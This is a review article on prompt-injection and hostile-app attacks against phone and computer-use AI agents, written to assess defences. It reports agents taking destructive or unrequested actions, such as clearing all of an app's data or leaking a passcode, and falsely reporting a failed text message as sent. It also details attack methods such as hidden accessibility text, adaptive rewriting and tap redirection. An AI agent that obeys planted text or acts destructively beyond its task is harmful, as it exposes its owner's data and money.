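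On this view, neither blocking nor safeguards remove the cause of the risk, which is that the agent works from a mixture of trusted and untrusted text. A bank that blocks an agent protects its own app, but the agent still reads strangers' text everywhere else. A filter or a confirmation step has to catch the mistakes that this mixture causes.

### No record of who wrote what

In a screenshot, a restaurant's opening hours, a review and an advertisement are all just pixels in one image. In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) found that computer-use agents also lack provenance, a record of where each input came from. They concentrated on OpenAI's Operator but saw similar behaviour in several other products, so they blame common design patterns rather than any one model or vendor.

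The accessibility tree is slightly better, because each item in it carries the name of the app that supplied it. In *From Observations to Authorized Actions*, Ahn and Lee (2026) tested an app displaying a web page that embedded a second document from a different web address, the way many sites embed advertisements. Each document could report its own address inside the browser, but an accessibility service received the text of both under the same app name, with neither address in the attached fields. Ahn and Lee got the same result on unmodified Android 16.

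This is a gap in what Android passes on, so engineers could close it. Ahn and Lee modified a browser to send the address along with the text. Their prototype blocked sharing of an item from an unapproved site but allowed sharing of an identical item from an approved site. The prototype isn't ready for use because they only simulated the user's approval and a malicious app could impersonate the browser. Zhang and colleagues point out that Android also gives third-party agents no trusted way to recognize a genuine system dialog, and they suggest cryptographically signed interface elements.

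Even a complete set of addresses wouldn't identify who wrote each piece of text, though. A chat app displays messages from everyone who writes to the user, and a review site publishes reviews by thousands of strangers under one address. Addresses would distinguish the restaurant's page from an embedded advertisement, but not the restaurant's own words from the reviews beside them.

An agent can't distrust everything from outside either, because many errands need outside text. Ahn and Lee built a monitor that held back a message if the agent had read an untrusted app within the past minute. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, chose the attacker's target in all ten attack trials, and the monitor stopped every one of those messages. It also stopped all ten harmless messages that followed the same reading. Ahn and Lee also looked at 33 tasks involving sensitive details, such as a recipient, in AgentDojo,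 a set of office, travel and banking tasks for AI agents. In 13 of them, at least one such detail appeared only in the surrounding material and not in the user's request.

The missing record matters less if the model resists planted text well. Five commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google never chose the attacker's target in 256 trials, but Ahn and Lee caution that this doesn't prove the models are robust.

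### The whole screen for the smallest task

Security engineers try to give a program only the permissions its task requires, a principle called least privilege. *Visual Authority Drift* (2026) applies it strictly to agents. Access beyond what the task needs counts as over-authorisation even if the agent completes the task correctly, and refusing access the task needs also counts as a failure.

An agent that works from the screen can hardly meet this standard, because it has to see the whole screen to find the part it needs. Zou and colleagues call this the "Privilege Paradox". Limiting the agent to particular apps, as Google plans to do, reduces the problem, but the agent still sees the whole screen within those apps.

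Software on the phone could mask the irrelevant parts of a screenshot before it goes to the company's servers. *CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that works out from the owner's request which people or items the task concerns, checks what sort of screen is open, and masks private content that doesn't match. If the owner wants to send Bob a beach photo, it should mask the other photos. In 28 tasks with private details planted on the screens, the prototype cut a leakage score from 0.766 to 0.268 on successful runs. Replacing only sensitive text lowered the score just to 0.752, because faces, pictures and health displays also reveal private information.

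Masking cut the number of tasks the agent completed on AndroidWorld, a standard set of 116 phone tasks, from 77 to 64. Zou and colleagues dismiss masking as a patch that doesn't fix the root cause. That seems too harsh with respect to privacy, since masking stopped most of the measured leakage, but it doesn't limit which buttons the agent may press.

Setting such limits is hard because a tap has no fixed meaning. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, compare a click with a function for sending email. The function has separate inputs for the recipient, subject and text, whereas the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on where it lands. A rule against emailing strangers is easy to apply to the function, but to apply it to a click, software first has to interpret the screen, and it can make the same mistakes as the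 agent in doing so.

### Doubao at four stages of its work

Zou and colleagues tested Doubao without access to its code and sorted the weaknesses they found by stage: identity, perception, reasoning and action. They describe individual cases, which show that a failure can happen but not how often it does.

Identity concerns whether the agent and the apps can identify each other. Apps can't identify the agent, and Doubao was bad at identifying apps. When the user asked for WeChat or Gmail, it opened a counterfeit. This is a real weakness but a poor argument against screen control in particular. Android records which cryptographic key signed each app, so ordinary program code could check the key before the agent opens an app.

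The perception trial is more worrying. The user asked Doubao to check a recent email, which was a phishing message, and Doubao tapped its link without checking the address. When the link failed to open in the email app, Doubao copied the address and opened it in the browser without warning the user. Persistence helps an agent finish errands, but here it led Doubao to a site that nobody had asked it to visit.

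At the reasoning stage, Zou and colleagues object to mixing the owner's request with text from the screen. Citing earlier research, they also warn that false information, such as a made-up preference for a certain bank, could enter the agent's long-term memory and distort later tasks. In their own trial of this stage, they used a malicious app already installed on the phone to mislead Doubao while it was reading email.

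At the action stage, Zou and colleagues found that Doubao has permission to capture even secure content, in addition to INJECT_EVENTS. In practice, Android's secure-screen mark still stopped it from taking a screenshot of a protected page, and it refused to delete emails or transfer money. But when the user told it to forward the latest message, it forwarded one that contained a verification code. The researchers consider the existing limits too blunt because those limits reduce risk largely by keeping the agent out of whole apps.

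### Aura compared with Doubao

The alternative is for agents to call functions that apps declare. In Aura, the design that Zou and colleagues propose, a central agent interprets the owner's request and delegates the work, but can't operate other apps. Each app supplies functions or its own agent, which receives only the details it needs, while a protected part of the operating system checks identities and holds back sensitive actions. A booking agent, for example, could not read notifications. The design depends on apps cooperating. Prompt injection also remains possible, since a function that fetches restaurant reviews will also fetch planted ones. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), the output of such tools enters the model's context with no record of origin, just as screenshots do. Ahn and Lee's agent read the screen but acted through Google's AppFunctions. Without extra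 checks, the attacker's message still went through in all ten trials with the small model. Zou and colleagues warn that giving AI models direct access to functions, without a boundary in the operating system, creates a new opening for attackers.

To compare Aura with two modes of Doubao, they chose 80 tasks from MobileSafetyBench, a published test of how safely agents operate phones.

| | Doubao, standard mode | Doubao, Pro mode | Aura |
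|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk tasks completed | 26 of 35 (74.3%) | 27 of 35 (77.1%) | 33 of 35 (94.3%) |
| Attack success on high-risk tasks | 19 of 45 (42.2%) | 18 of 45 (40.0%) | 2 of 45 (4.4%) |
| Average time per low-risk task | about 441 seconds | about 513 seconds | about 69 seconds |

Some of the improvement on low-risk tasks plausibly comes from calling functions instead of operating the screen. On a phone without a SIM card, Doubao reported that it had sent a text message although the screen displayed an error. A function would have returned a failure status that code can check. Doubao also got stuck on a list of Bluetooth devices that kept refreshing.

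Zou and colleagues report Doubao's attack success rate as roughly 40% in the abstract but over 50% in the introduction, and both figures remain in a revision dated 13 February. The results table supports the lower figure. The higher one may leave out the ten tasks that tested planted instructions, all of which Doubao resisted. Without those tasks, its rate is between 51% and 56%, depending on the mode and on whether the total number of high-risk tasks is taken as 45 (the headline total) or 46 (the sum of the categories).

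Doubao never followed a planted instruction on those ten tasks, which were designed to test this. That matters more than the discrepancy, because planted instructions are central to the case against screens. Most of Doubao's failures involved private information or requests that it should have refused on ethical grounds. "Attack success" in this comparison therefore mostly means that the agent did something harmful on its user's behalf, with no outsider steering it. Zou and colleagues suspect that ByteDance had patched only known kinds of planted instruction. They cite a memo about making an illegal chemical, which Doubao completed despite a warning in the text. But the user had told it to fill in the memo, so this case shows poor judgement about content rather than a hijacked agent.

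Another case suggests that knowing where text came from wouldn't be enough. The user told the agent to forward a memo that contained a passcode and a note not to include the passcode in the message. Doubao sent the passcode anyway, while Aura blocked the message because it conflicted with the note. To handle this case correctly, an agent has to follow instructions it finds during the task, which it must not do with a planted review.

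Aura's designers ran the comparison themselves, under unequal conditions. Doubao is a commercial product that had to deal with real screens, while Aura ran on a simulated phone with mock functions and Google's Gemini-3-Flash model. Every simulated app cooperated, which real apps may not do. Aura also uses an AI model to check sensitive actions against the owner's request, and a manufacturer could add a similar check to an agent that uses the screen. The drop to 4.4% may be due as much to the different model, the extra checks and the cooperative apps as to the switch from screens to functions, and the test can't separate these effects.

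### Planning before looking

Other researchers still let the agent control the phone through the screen, but try to contain the risk. In *AOHP* (2026), the operating system tracks sensitive data as it moves between apps' screens and files, and can ask the owner to approve its use. This could catch the agent copying a private chat into a booking form, even if the agent had not flagged this as a problem.

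Foerster and colleagues instead isolate the planning in agents that operate computers. One AI model writes the whole plan before seeing the screen, with branches for what might appear, such as a cookie banner or a login page. A second model looks at the screen only to answer questions in the plan, such as whether a banner is visible or where a button is. Text planted on a web page therefore can't add a step to the plan. So at least on computers, a design can stop planted text from giving an agent new orders, contrary to the strongest version of the case against control through the screen.

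The protection makes the agent considerably less capable. On OSWorld, a standard set of computer tasks, the design retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models. It also works poorly for tasks whose steps are on the screen, such as "do everything on my to-do list", because the planner can't read the list.

An attacker can still deceive the model that looks at the screen. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie banner, so that the agent's routine step for handling such banners could lead it to the attacker's site. *Secure-CUA* (2026) describes a related attack in which text on a page misleads the model about where to click. In both cases the plan is unchanged, but the agent clicks in the wrong place. Because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could check, Foerster and colleagues expect any defence against such deception to reduce the risk without guaranteeing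 protection.

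## Can an agent tell its user's instructions from text on the screen?

Phone agents can't reliably tell their user's instructions from text on the screen. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, text planted in messages, web pages and product listings steered some agents in none of the trials and others in more than four out of five. The results depended heavily on the AI model and the attacker's skill, particularly how well the text suited the agent's task and how many attempts the attacker had to get it right.

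The weakness arises because the AI model receives the owner's request and the contents of the screen in a single stream of text. The agent program can label the parts, and AI companies train their models to give the owner's request more weight than the rest. But the labels are part of the same input, and no other software enforces them, so keeping the two apart depends on the model's training.

An agent needs many of the instructions on the screen, so a developer can't fix this by telling the model to ignore them all. Forms specify a date format, and error messages explain how to continue. An agent that ignored these would soon get stuck.

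### From a contact note to the wrong action

Deivasigamani and colleagues planted one of their instructions in the notes field of a contact called "Mom". The owner asked the agent to find this contact and report its details. When the agent opened the Contacts app, Android provided the accessibility tree with the contact's details, including the note. The agent program then passed all of this to the AI model along with the owner's request.

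The note tied the phone's build number to the request for contact details. A person would find that odd, since a build number has nothing to do with a contact. But the agent had been asked for everything about this contact, and the note gave it a reason to include the build number. When the attack worked, the agent left Contacts, opened the settings, looked up the build number and added it to its report.

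With Google's open model Gemma4 running on MobileRun, an open-source agent framework, the agent started this detour in all 20 trials and completed it in 17. With Alibaba's Qwen3.6, also an open model, it completed the detour in 13 of 20. On the other framework, Mobile-Use, the agent followed the note in three of five trials with Gemma4 and in none with Qwen3.6.

### Nine places, two frameworks, two models

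The experiment consisted of 420 trials on Samsung phones, 340 with MobileRun and 80 with Mobile-Use. MobileRun ran in four configurations. The model either chose each action directly or worked as a manager that planned and an executor that acted, and each arrangement ran both with and without screenshots. Mobile-Use divides the work among several specialised agents and always used both screenshots and the accessibility tree. The table gives the number of completed attacks.

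| Where the planted text was | MobileRun, Gemma4 | MobileRun, Qwen3.6 | Mobile-Use, Gemma4 | Mobile-Use, Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Overlay in the browser the agent was using | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Browser overlay during a task in another app | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Accessibility tree only | 19 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
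| Terms and conditions on a web page | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Calendar entry | 14 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Shopping list | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Contact note | 17 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| The framework's own guide to an app | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | not tested | not tested |
| Average attack success rate | 0.822 | 0.544 | 0.750 | 0.150 |

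The 0.150 for Mobile-Use with Qwen3.6 is an average of eight very different results. Four of the six completed attacks came from the web page, where the rate was 0.8, and the other two came from text in the accessibility tree. The average therefore understates the risk for an owner who mainly uses the agent to read web pages. Qwen3.6 never finished the calendar attack, but it adopted the planted instruction in three of the five trials and started acting on it in two.

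MobileRun's average attack success rates include a ninth route that Mobile-Use lacks, a poisoned guide that MobileRun consults when planning. This attack worked every time and would matter most if many phones shared the guide. Over the eight routes common to both frameworks, MobileRun's rates fall to 0.80 with Gemma4 and 0.49 with Qwen3.6.

Mobile-Use isn't clearly safer than its closest counterpart, MobileRun with a manager, an executor and screenshots. With Qwen3.6, 6 of 40 attacks succeeded against Mobile-Use and 18 of 40 against MobileRun. With Gemma4, 30 succeeded against Mobile-Use and 23 against MobileRun. Splitting the work among more agents may help one model and not another, perhaps because each agent in the chain can pass on the planted text as if it were part of the plan.

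With five trials per combination, the measured failure rates are also imprecise. An agent that fails half the time would fail all five trials in about one experiment in 32, so the usual 95% range for five failures in five is about 48% to 100%. No failures in five trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 52%, so Mobile-Use with Qwen3.6 could be quite vulnerable to planted shopping lists even though this experiment didn't show it. The trials may also not have been fully independent, since a settings page left open after one attack could make the next one easier. However, chance is unlikely to explain the larger differences. On MobileRun, Qwen3.6 completed the attack from the shopping list 18 times in 20, but only once in 20 when the text came from an overlay unrelated to its task.

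Adding screenshots helped in three of the four setups. It cut Gemma4's average rate from 0.89 to 0.62 when the model worked through a manager, but raised it slightly, from 0.85 to 0.90, when the model chose actions directly. Qwen3.6's rate fell from 0.55 to 0.43 in direct mode and from 0.58 to 0.51 with a manager. Gemma4's improvement with a manager came from notifications, overlays, the calendar and the contact note. Its results for the web page and the shopping list didn't improve.

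### Text that the owner cannot see

Apps put text in the accessibility tree without displaying it so that a screen reader can describe a photo or name an icon-only button. Deivasigamani and colleagues hid an instruction this way in a test app, which was one of the more effective of the nine places they tried.

On Mobile-Use, even Qwen3.6 started the attacker's task in four of five trials, although it finished in only two. An owner watching the phone would have seen nothing suspicious until the agent opened the settings.

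Screenshots made almost no difference to this attack, even though they would be expected to help most here because the planted text doesn't appear in them. On MobileRun, Gemma4 completed the attack in 9 of 10 trials without screenshots and 10 of 10 with them, while Qwen3.6 completed it in 7 of 10 without and 6 of 10 with them. The mismatch between the planted text and the screenshot was evidence that something was wrong, but the models usually completed the attack anyway.

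A separate program could compare the accessibility tree with the screenshot and flag text that appears only in the tree, a check that Deivasigamani and colleagues suggest but haven't tested. It would have to avoid flagging the descriptions that blind users rely on, which also appear only in the tree. The attack requires more access than writing a review, since only someone who controls what the app puts in the tree can add hidden text there. Agents that work purely from screenshots avoid this problem, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a screenshot can also capture things an installed app has drawn so faintly that people overlook them.

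### Text that suits the errand

Some kinds of planted text work better than bluntly worded commands. *Hijacking JARVIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared three levels of attacker effort in a test called AgentHazard. The attacker could control only what outsiders normally write, such as posts, messages and product descriptions, not the app or Android itself. A program on the test phone swapped the planted text into the screen and the accessibility tree while the agent worked.

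A bare command to tap something misled the agents in 9.8% of cases on average. Linking the command to the agent's task raised this to 24.8%, and text written by hand for each task raised it to 28.8%. Linking the command to the task took only a simple formula, so an attacker who can guess the agent's task can get most of the effect with little work. Repeating the same text on a screen didn't make the attack more effective.

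In one trial, the owner asked an agent running on GPT-4o to delete a single recipe from a recipe app. The planted text claimed that the task was impossible. The agent concluded that the app was broken, went to the phone's settings and cleared all of the app's data, which deleted every recipe. The planted text hadn't told it to do that. The agent believed a false statement and chose a destructive remedy by itself. Even a perfect separation of instructions from information wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent treated the text as information. It would have needed to doubt the text or ask before deleting anything.

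A later paper by the same team, *Mobile GUI Agents under Real-world Threats* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), expanded the test to 122 live tasks in 12 apps and more than 3,000 separate scenarios built from 33 commercial apps. Planted text led agents to take the attacker's chosen action in 42.0% of the live tasks and 36.1% of the separate scenarios. The share of live tasks completed fell from 30.8% to 17.2%. The chosen action was either tapping in the wrong place or stopping the task early, so many of these failures would annoy an owner more than harm them, though a wrong tap on a payment page could do serious harm.

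In *MIRAGE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) went further in avoiding explicit commands. Their software rewrote comments, reviews and profile texts in 96 real screenshots from ten apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp and TikTok. An AI reviewer rejected any text that read like an explicit order. On the resulting 1,111 altered screenshots, five models took the attacker's intended action between 23.0% and 30.2% of the time.

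Success depended more on what the attacker wanted the agent to do than on which model it used. Prompts to wait, swipe or follow a link succeeded most often, presumably because apps constantly display similar guidance. The clearest of these succeeded in up to 88% of cases. Attempts to get the agent to follow an account or switch on a permission succeeded 17% to 26% of the time. Success also varied by app, from 20% on TikTok to 43% on Amazon, which Guo and colleagues link to how much of the screen shows content written by other users.

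These figures describe a single decision on a single screen. Guo and colleagues didn't measure whether an agent would notice its mistake on the next screen. They also didn't measure how often the same models made the wrong choice on unaltered screenshots, so some of the successes may be ordinary errors. Texts that looked realistic worked no better than clumsy ones (correlation -0.03), so a filter that looks for badly rendered text would miss many of the effective attacks. When the researchers tried an AI model as such a filter, it caught 58.7% of the altered screenshots but also rejected 36.5% of the genuine ones.

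People are no better than agents at recognizing planted instructions when the text is long and dull. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 39 people and six agents, which operated a browser rather than a phone, on 234 web pages. The pages covered six kinds of manipulation, one of which was hiding instructions in privacy policies. The hidden instructions succeeded against OpenAI's Operator in 18% of cases and against an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 74%, with the other four agents in between. But Operator also completed only about half of its tasks on the pages with hidden instructions.

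Of the 39 people, 38 accepted the planted policy, and 35 also entered sensitive information that the task didn't need. The agents failed because they read the whole policy and acted on it, whereas most people don't read privacy policies. The two failure rates aren't strictly comparable, because an agent had to carry out the hidden instruction to count as failing, while a person only had to agree and fill in the form. Still, the results weaken the case for relying on an owner who watches the agent to catch what it misses.

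### Attackers who can try again

All the tests so far fix the planted text in advance, so the attacker gets only one attempt. A real attacker could buy the same phone or download the same framework, try a text, see why it failed and improve it. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated this process in *Mobile Probe*.

Their software first watches the agent carry out a task normally. It then looks for a page where outsiders can write and where the agent is about to do something important, such as sending a message. An AI model drafts several planted texts for that page, and other models discard the unconvincing ones. The software runs the agent against one of the remaining drafts, assesses how far the agent followed it, and rewrites the text based on the result. It may run the agent up to 15 times per case.

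Jin and colleagues tested three agents on 83 cases in 12 apps, all on an emulated Android phone. In 44 cases, the attacker planted text in emails, messages, posts or product listings. In the other 39, a tampered app displayed a fake dialog. The agents were Gemini 3.1 Pro by itself, the same model paired with a smaller one that works out where to tap, and GUI-Owl, an open model small enough to run on a phone.

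| Attack | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro with a tapping model | GUI-Owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates from earlier tests | 6.8% | 8.0% | 34.5% |
| One text written by an AI model, no retries | 8.0% | 9.2% | 15.7% |
| Up to 15 tries, all cases | 85.1% | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Up to 15 tries, planted text only | 81.8% | 78.0% | 78.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared about five times as resistant as GUI-Owl to fixed attack templates, but that advantage disappeared once the attacker could revise the text. A low attack success rate with fixed templates may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent would handle an attacker who had prepared for that agent.

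The 85% is the share of cases in which the attacker found a wording that worked within 15 tries, not the chance that any one planted text will hijack an agent. If each try had an independent 12% chance of success, 15 tries would succeed at least once in about 85% of cases. The quality of the search evidently mattered too, since two earlier methods with the same 15 tries reached only 57% and 41% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. With rewriting switched off, the paper's own method fell to 28.5%.

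The simulated attacker also knew exactly what the owner would ask for and had watched the agent do it. Someone writing a product review can guess that an agent reading it is probably shopping, but can't fit the text to one particular request. A company that runs its AI model on its own servers can also change the model or its filters at any time, which could stop a text that worked in testing from working in a real attack. The 85% figure is therefore too pessimistic for a stranger attacking phones at random, but more realistic for an attacker who knows the target's routine and has a copy of the agent.

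Attacks meant to spoil the owner's task counted as successful if the task failed, but Gemini 3.1 Pro failed about 45% of the tasks even when nobody attacked it, so some of those failures may not have been caused by the attack. This can't have inflated the overall result much, because attacks meant to leak or alter information succeeded more often (89% and 92%) than those meant to cause failure (75%).

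Many hijacked agents still finished the task their owner had given them. On tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro could normally complete, it still did so in 68% of the successful attacks aimed at leaking or altering information. For GUI-Owl, the share was 46%. Jin and colleagues infer that attacks could become harder to notice as agents become more capable. An owner who asked for a reply to a message would see that the reply had gone out and have no obvious reason to check what else the agent had sent.

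Their test also reveals a flaw in older tests. When an expert chose in advance where to plant the text, Gemini 3.1 Pro never came across it in 13% of cases and GUI-Owl in 23%. Counting these cases as resistance makes an agent look safer than it is, especially one that navigates poorly.

Researchers have done similar work on a phone that was on sale. *When AI starts to take actions*, by Shi of the security company DARKNAVY, describes an attack on an "AI-native smartphone" whose agent controls every app. Shi doesn't name the phone, but Positive Technologies connects DARKNAVY's research with ByteDance's Doubao assistant. Despite the phone's safeguards, Shi could steer the agent into actions of the attacker's choosing and access private data, including messages, photos and the assistant's stored memory.

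Shi also watched the defences on the company's servers change in response to attacks. As of February 2026, one technique still worked against the latest defences. The summary of the talk contains no success rates, and the finding predates the consumer phone that ByteDance and Nubia released in September.

Zou and colleagues, also in February 2026, found that Doubao resisted planted instructions in all ten tasks. This is compatible with Shi's success, because those tasks came from a published test, whose texts a company can prepare for, while Shi kept adapting to the defences. The fixed and adaptive rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro differ in much the same way.

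### Whether newer models resist better

AI companies can fairly answer that some of these tests used old models. In the separate scenarios of the enlarged AgentHazard test, planted text misled GPT-4o in 63.2% of cases, GPT-5 in 24.5% and Claude 4 Sonnet in 11.3% when the models had both the screenshot and the accessibility tree. The five commercial models in Ahn and Lee's experiment never chose the attacker's target. The fixed templates that fooled GUI-Owl a third of the time mostly failed against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

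GPT-5's rate was 11.5% with the accessibility tree alone and more than doubled when it also received a screenshot of the same screen. For Claude 4 Sonnet, adding the screenshot made no real difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that vision helps agents do their job but makes them easier to mislead. The opposite happened in most of the MobileRun configurations. The two experiments used different models and different planted texts, and neither isolates the cause.

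Results on somewhat newer models are much less encouraging. In *MobileWorldSafety*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on 142 tasks in 13 Android apps. They wrote separate planted text for each task, then inspected the phone to see, for instance, whether an email had gone to the attacker's address. Gemini 3 Pro carried out the attack fully or partly in 87 of the 130 runs in which it reached the planted text (66.9%). It completed its owner's task without following the attack in only 39 of those runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went along with the attack in 57 of 120 runs (47.5%).

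Gemini 3 Pro did much worse on MobileWorldSafety than its successor did against fixed templates. The successor may be better, but the attack texts also differed. The templates came from other tests, with only the names and details replaced, and often didn't suit the page, whereas the MobileWorldSafety texts fit the task at hand. MobileWorldSafety's attack rate also counts partial successes and leaves out runs in which the agent never reached the text. A model's resistance therefore depends heavily on who wrote the attack, and comparing rates from different tests can mislead.

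The lowest rate in MobileWorldSafety, 40.4%, belonged to MAI-UI-8B, a small model trained to operate screens. It never reached the planted text in 53 of the 142 tasks, and Chen and colleagues attribute its apparent safety largely to such clumsiness. The rate already excludes those 53 tasks, so clumsiness can't be the whole explanation, though it might have stopped some other attacks halfway. UI-TARS-1.5, another model trained for screens, did much better in AgentHazard's live tasks. Planted text misled it only 8.8% of the time and hardly affected its work. Such training may help, but it evidently doesn't guarantee resistance.

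More reasoning didn't help either. Gemini 3 Flash went along with the attack in 57.9% of runs when it reasoned at length before acting and in 51.2% when it didn't. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that longer reasoning helps a model recognize planted text. When it reasoned at length, the agent more often carried out part of the attack instead of giving up.

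A plain warning works better. When Chen and colleagues added a standing instruction to treat content from the phone as untrusted, the rate fell from 51.6% to 37.0% for Qwen3.5 and from 57.9% to 41.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. Most of the improvement came from agents that stopped without finishing their owner's task. These stops rose from 2 to 20 for Qwen3.5 and from 5 to 19 for Gemini 3 Flash, while the number of tasks completed safely barely changed for Qwen3.5 and rose by five for Gemini. Stopping is usually better than leaking a message to a stranger, so the warning is worth having. But if an agent often gives up when it meets suspicious text, a vandal can easily use such text to disable it.

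MobileWorldSafety found that text planted in the output of functions that agents call had the lowest attack success rate on all six agents, while text planted in emails and messages worked well on all four general-purpose models. The paper suggests that messages may carry an implied authority that models rarely question. This result supports having agents call functions rather than operate screens, although some attacks through function output still succeeded.

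AI companies have released stronger commercial models since Gemini 3.1 Pro. These may well resist the known texts better, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4o. But a better score on fixed texts wouldn't show whether they can also resist an attacker who gets 15 tries.

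## What can another app on the same phone do to the agent?

Another app can get an agent to press buttons that the app isn't allowed to press itself. In *Mind the Gap*, Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) built a hostile app with none of the permissions that Android classes as dangerous, which control access to private data and sensitive functions. They tested it on six open-source agents that work over ADB or through an accessibility service. The app got all six to send a text message, take a photo and install an app.

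The agent is a confused deputy here too, but the attacker is a program on the phone rather than someone who writes a message or a review. A program can also open other apps, draw windows and time its actions to coincide with the agent's.

### What the hostile app may already do

How much an agent adds to an attack depends on the permissions the hostile app already has. If the app runs an accessibility service, it can read the screen and press buttons without any agent. Ahn and Lee cite earlier research showing that if such an app can also draw overlays (windows on top of other apps), it has near-complete control of what the owner sees and does. Attacks that need these permissions therefore reveal less about agents than attacks that work without them.

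The overlay permission alone is much weaker, because it lets an app cover another app's screen but not press the buttons underneath. Android doesn't grant it by default, so Jin and colleagues left overlays out of their tests of what an unprivileged attacker could do. They did include fake dialogs that an app draws inside its own window, which need no permission.

### Seven attacks on agents run from a computer

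Zhang and colleagues put a hostile app on two ordinary Android phones and tested seven attacks on five open-source frameworks that control a phone over ADB. They ran each attack 20 times per framework and found every framework vulnerable to at least six. But what they counted as success varied a lot, as the table shows for six of the attacks.

| What the hostile app does | Permission it needs | What counted as success | Result |
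|---|---|---|---|
| Draws very faint text over other apps | Overlay | The AI model could read the text | 18 to 20 of 20, depending on the model |
| Puts text where the phone's rounded corners hide it | Overlay | The agent recognised the text | Worked on all five |
| Covers a login page with an imitation | Accessibility | The agent tried to enter the login details | 20 of 20 on all five |
| Alters a screenshot before the agent collects it | Storage | The model recognised the added content | 19 or 20 of 20 on four |
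| Listens in on text the agent sends to the phone's keyboard | None | The app captured the sensitive text | 20 of 20 on three |
| Reads typed text through an accessibility service | Accessibility | The app captured the sensitive text | 20 of 20 on all five |

In the faint-text trials, six AI models only had to read a harmless sentence. The trials show that a model can read text too faint for people to see, but not that an agent would obey instructions hidden this way. The same limit applies to the results for hidden corners and altered screenshots.

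Zhang and colleagues tested how agents behaved when shown a false login page. They told each agent to log in to WeChat, and the hostile app covered the real page with the false one as soon as WeChat opened. No agent noticed in any trial. However, the hostile app used an accessibility service to detect that WeChat had opened, and such a service can read typed text anyway, so the attack mainly adds a way to exploit an agent's lack of suspicion. A person might wonder why they had to log in again, although the researchers didn't test whether people would.

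Three of the frameworks leak typed text because they send some or all of it through a channel that any installed app can monitor without permission. Two of them use this channel only for characters that the normal method can't handle, such as Chinese ones. Developers can fix the leak by restricting which apps may receive the text. They can also prevent screenshot tampering by sending the image straight to the computer, as the MobA framework does, instead of saving it on the phone first. Zhang and colleagues know of no complete software fix for the hidden corners, though an agent could mask them.

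By combining several weaknesses, a hostile app with only overlay and storage permissions could also run a command on the computer controlling the phone.

### Do agents obey text that people overlook?

In *When Agents See Differently*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) added a decoy button to 13 open-source apps, along with cues meant to steer agents towards it. The cues stayed the same whatever the user asked for. Across 546 tasks with five research frameworks, agents using the altered apps tapped the decoy within five steps 67.2% of the time on average.

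Three of the frameworks read only a text description of the screen, so the cues they received were labels that the owner couldn't see. Faint text that people overlook could affect only the other two. One of these, AppAgent, works from screenshots alone and often obeyed such text, tapping the decoy in 56% to 84% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of task.

None of the 195 people in the study noticed the faint text without prompting. Of the 186 who looked at screenshots, 37.1% still couldn't see it after the researchers told them where to look. The other nine used the altered app on their own phones, and only two could see the text once they knew where it was. An owner who watches the agent work is therefore unlikely to notice what caused a wrong tap.

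False claims about the app's condition, such as that it wasn't ready for use, misled agents more often than recommendations of the decoy did (42.3% against 11.7% when each was used alone). More reasoning made agents more likely to be misled. On tasks that the app supported, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite tapped the decoy 43.3% of the time with minimal reasoning and 79.1% with the most. Li and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons longer may keep returning to the false claim as evidence.

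The decoy was inside the hostile app, though, and a tap there lets the attacker do little that the app couldn't do by itself. To gain new powers, the attacker has to make the agent's tap land outside the app.

### Why a correct decision can hit the wrong button

An agent takes a screenshot, waits for the AI model to choose an action, and then taps. In the tests by Qian and colleagues, the average delay between the screenshot and the tap ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task. Android delivers the tap to whatever is at that position when the tap arrives. This can go wrong even without an attacker. If a call comes in during that delay, a tap meant to send a message may answer the call instead.

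A hostile app can cause such a change on purpose, because Android lets the app on the screen open another app without special permission. Suppose the owner asks the agent to take a note in a notes app that is secretly hostile. The times below use the shortest average delay, that of the AutoGLM agent.

| Time | What the agent is doing | What is on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Takes a screenshot | The notes app, with a button for a new note |
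| 0 to 4 seconds | Waits while the model decides to tap that button | The notes app opens a shopping app, whose purchase button is in the same place |
| About 4.2 seconds | Taps the chosen position | The purchase button receives the tap |
| Next round | Takes a new screenshot | The shopping app, after the purchase |

The model made the right decision for the screen it saw. A filter for suspicious text would find none, because the notes app never displayed any. A model that resisted prompt injection perfectly would be no safer, because it would also choose the button for a new note.

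Qian and colleagues found that redirecting a single tap worked every time. They tried 15 harmful tasks on six agents, including uninstalling an app, sharing a photo and buying something online. Mobile-Agent-v3 and Droidrun carried out all 15, and the other four agents carried out 10 to 14.

Longer attacks exploited the agents' persistence. An agent that found itself in the wrong app usually tried to return to the notes app and continue, which gave the hostile app another tap to redirect. Three of the five agents in this test always returned, and the other two did so 45.7% of the time. Restricting an agent to certain apps made the attack more reliable, because the agent treated the shopping app as an error and went straight back. The outcome could differ if the operating system enforced the restriction by discarding taps outside the approved apps, but the researchers didn't test that.

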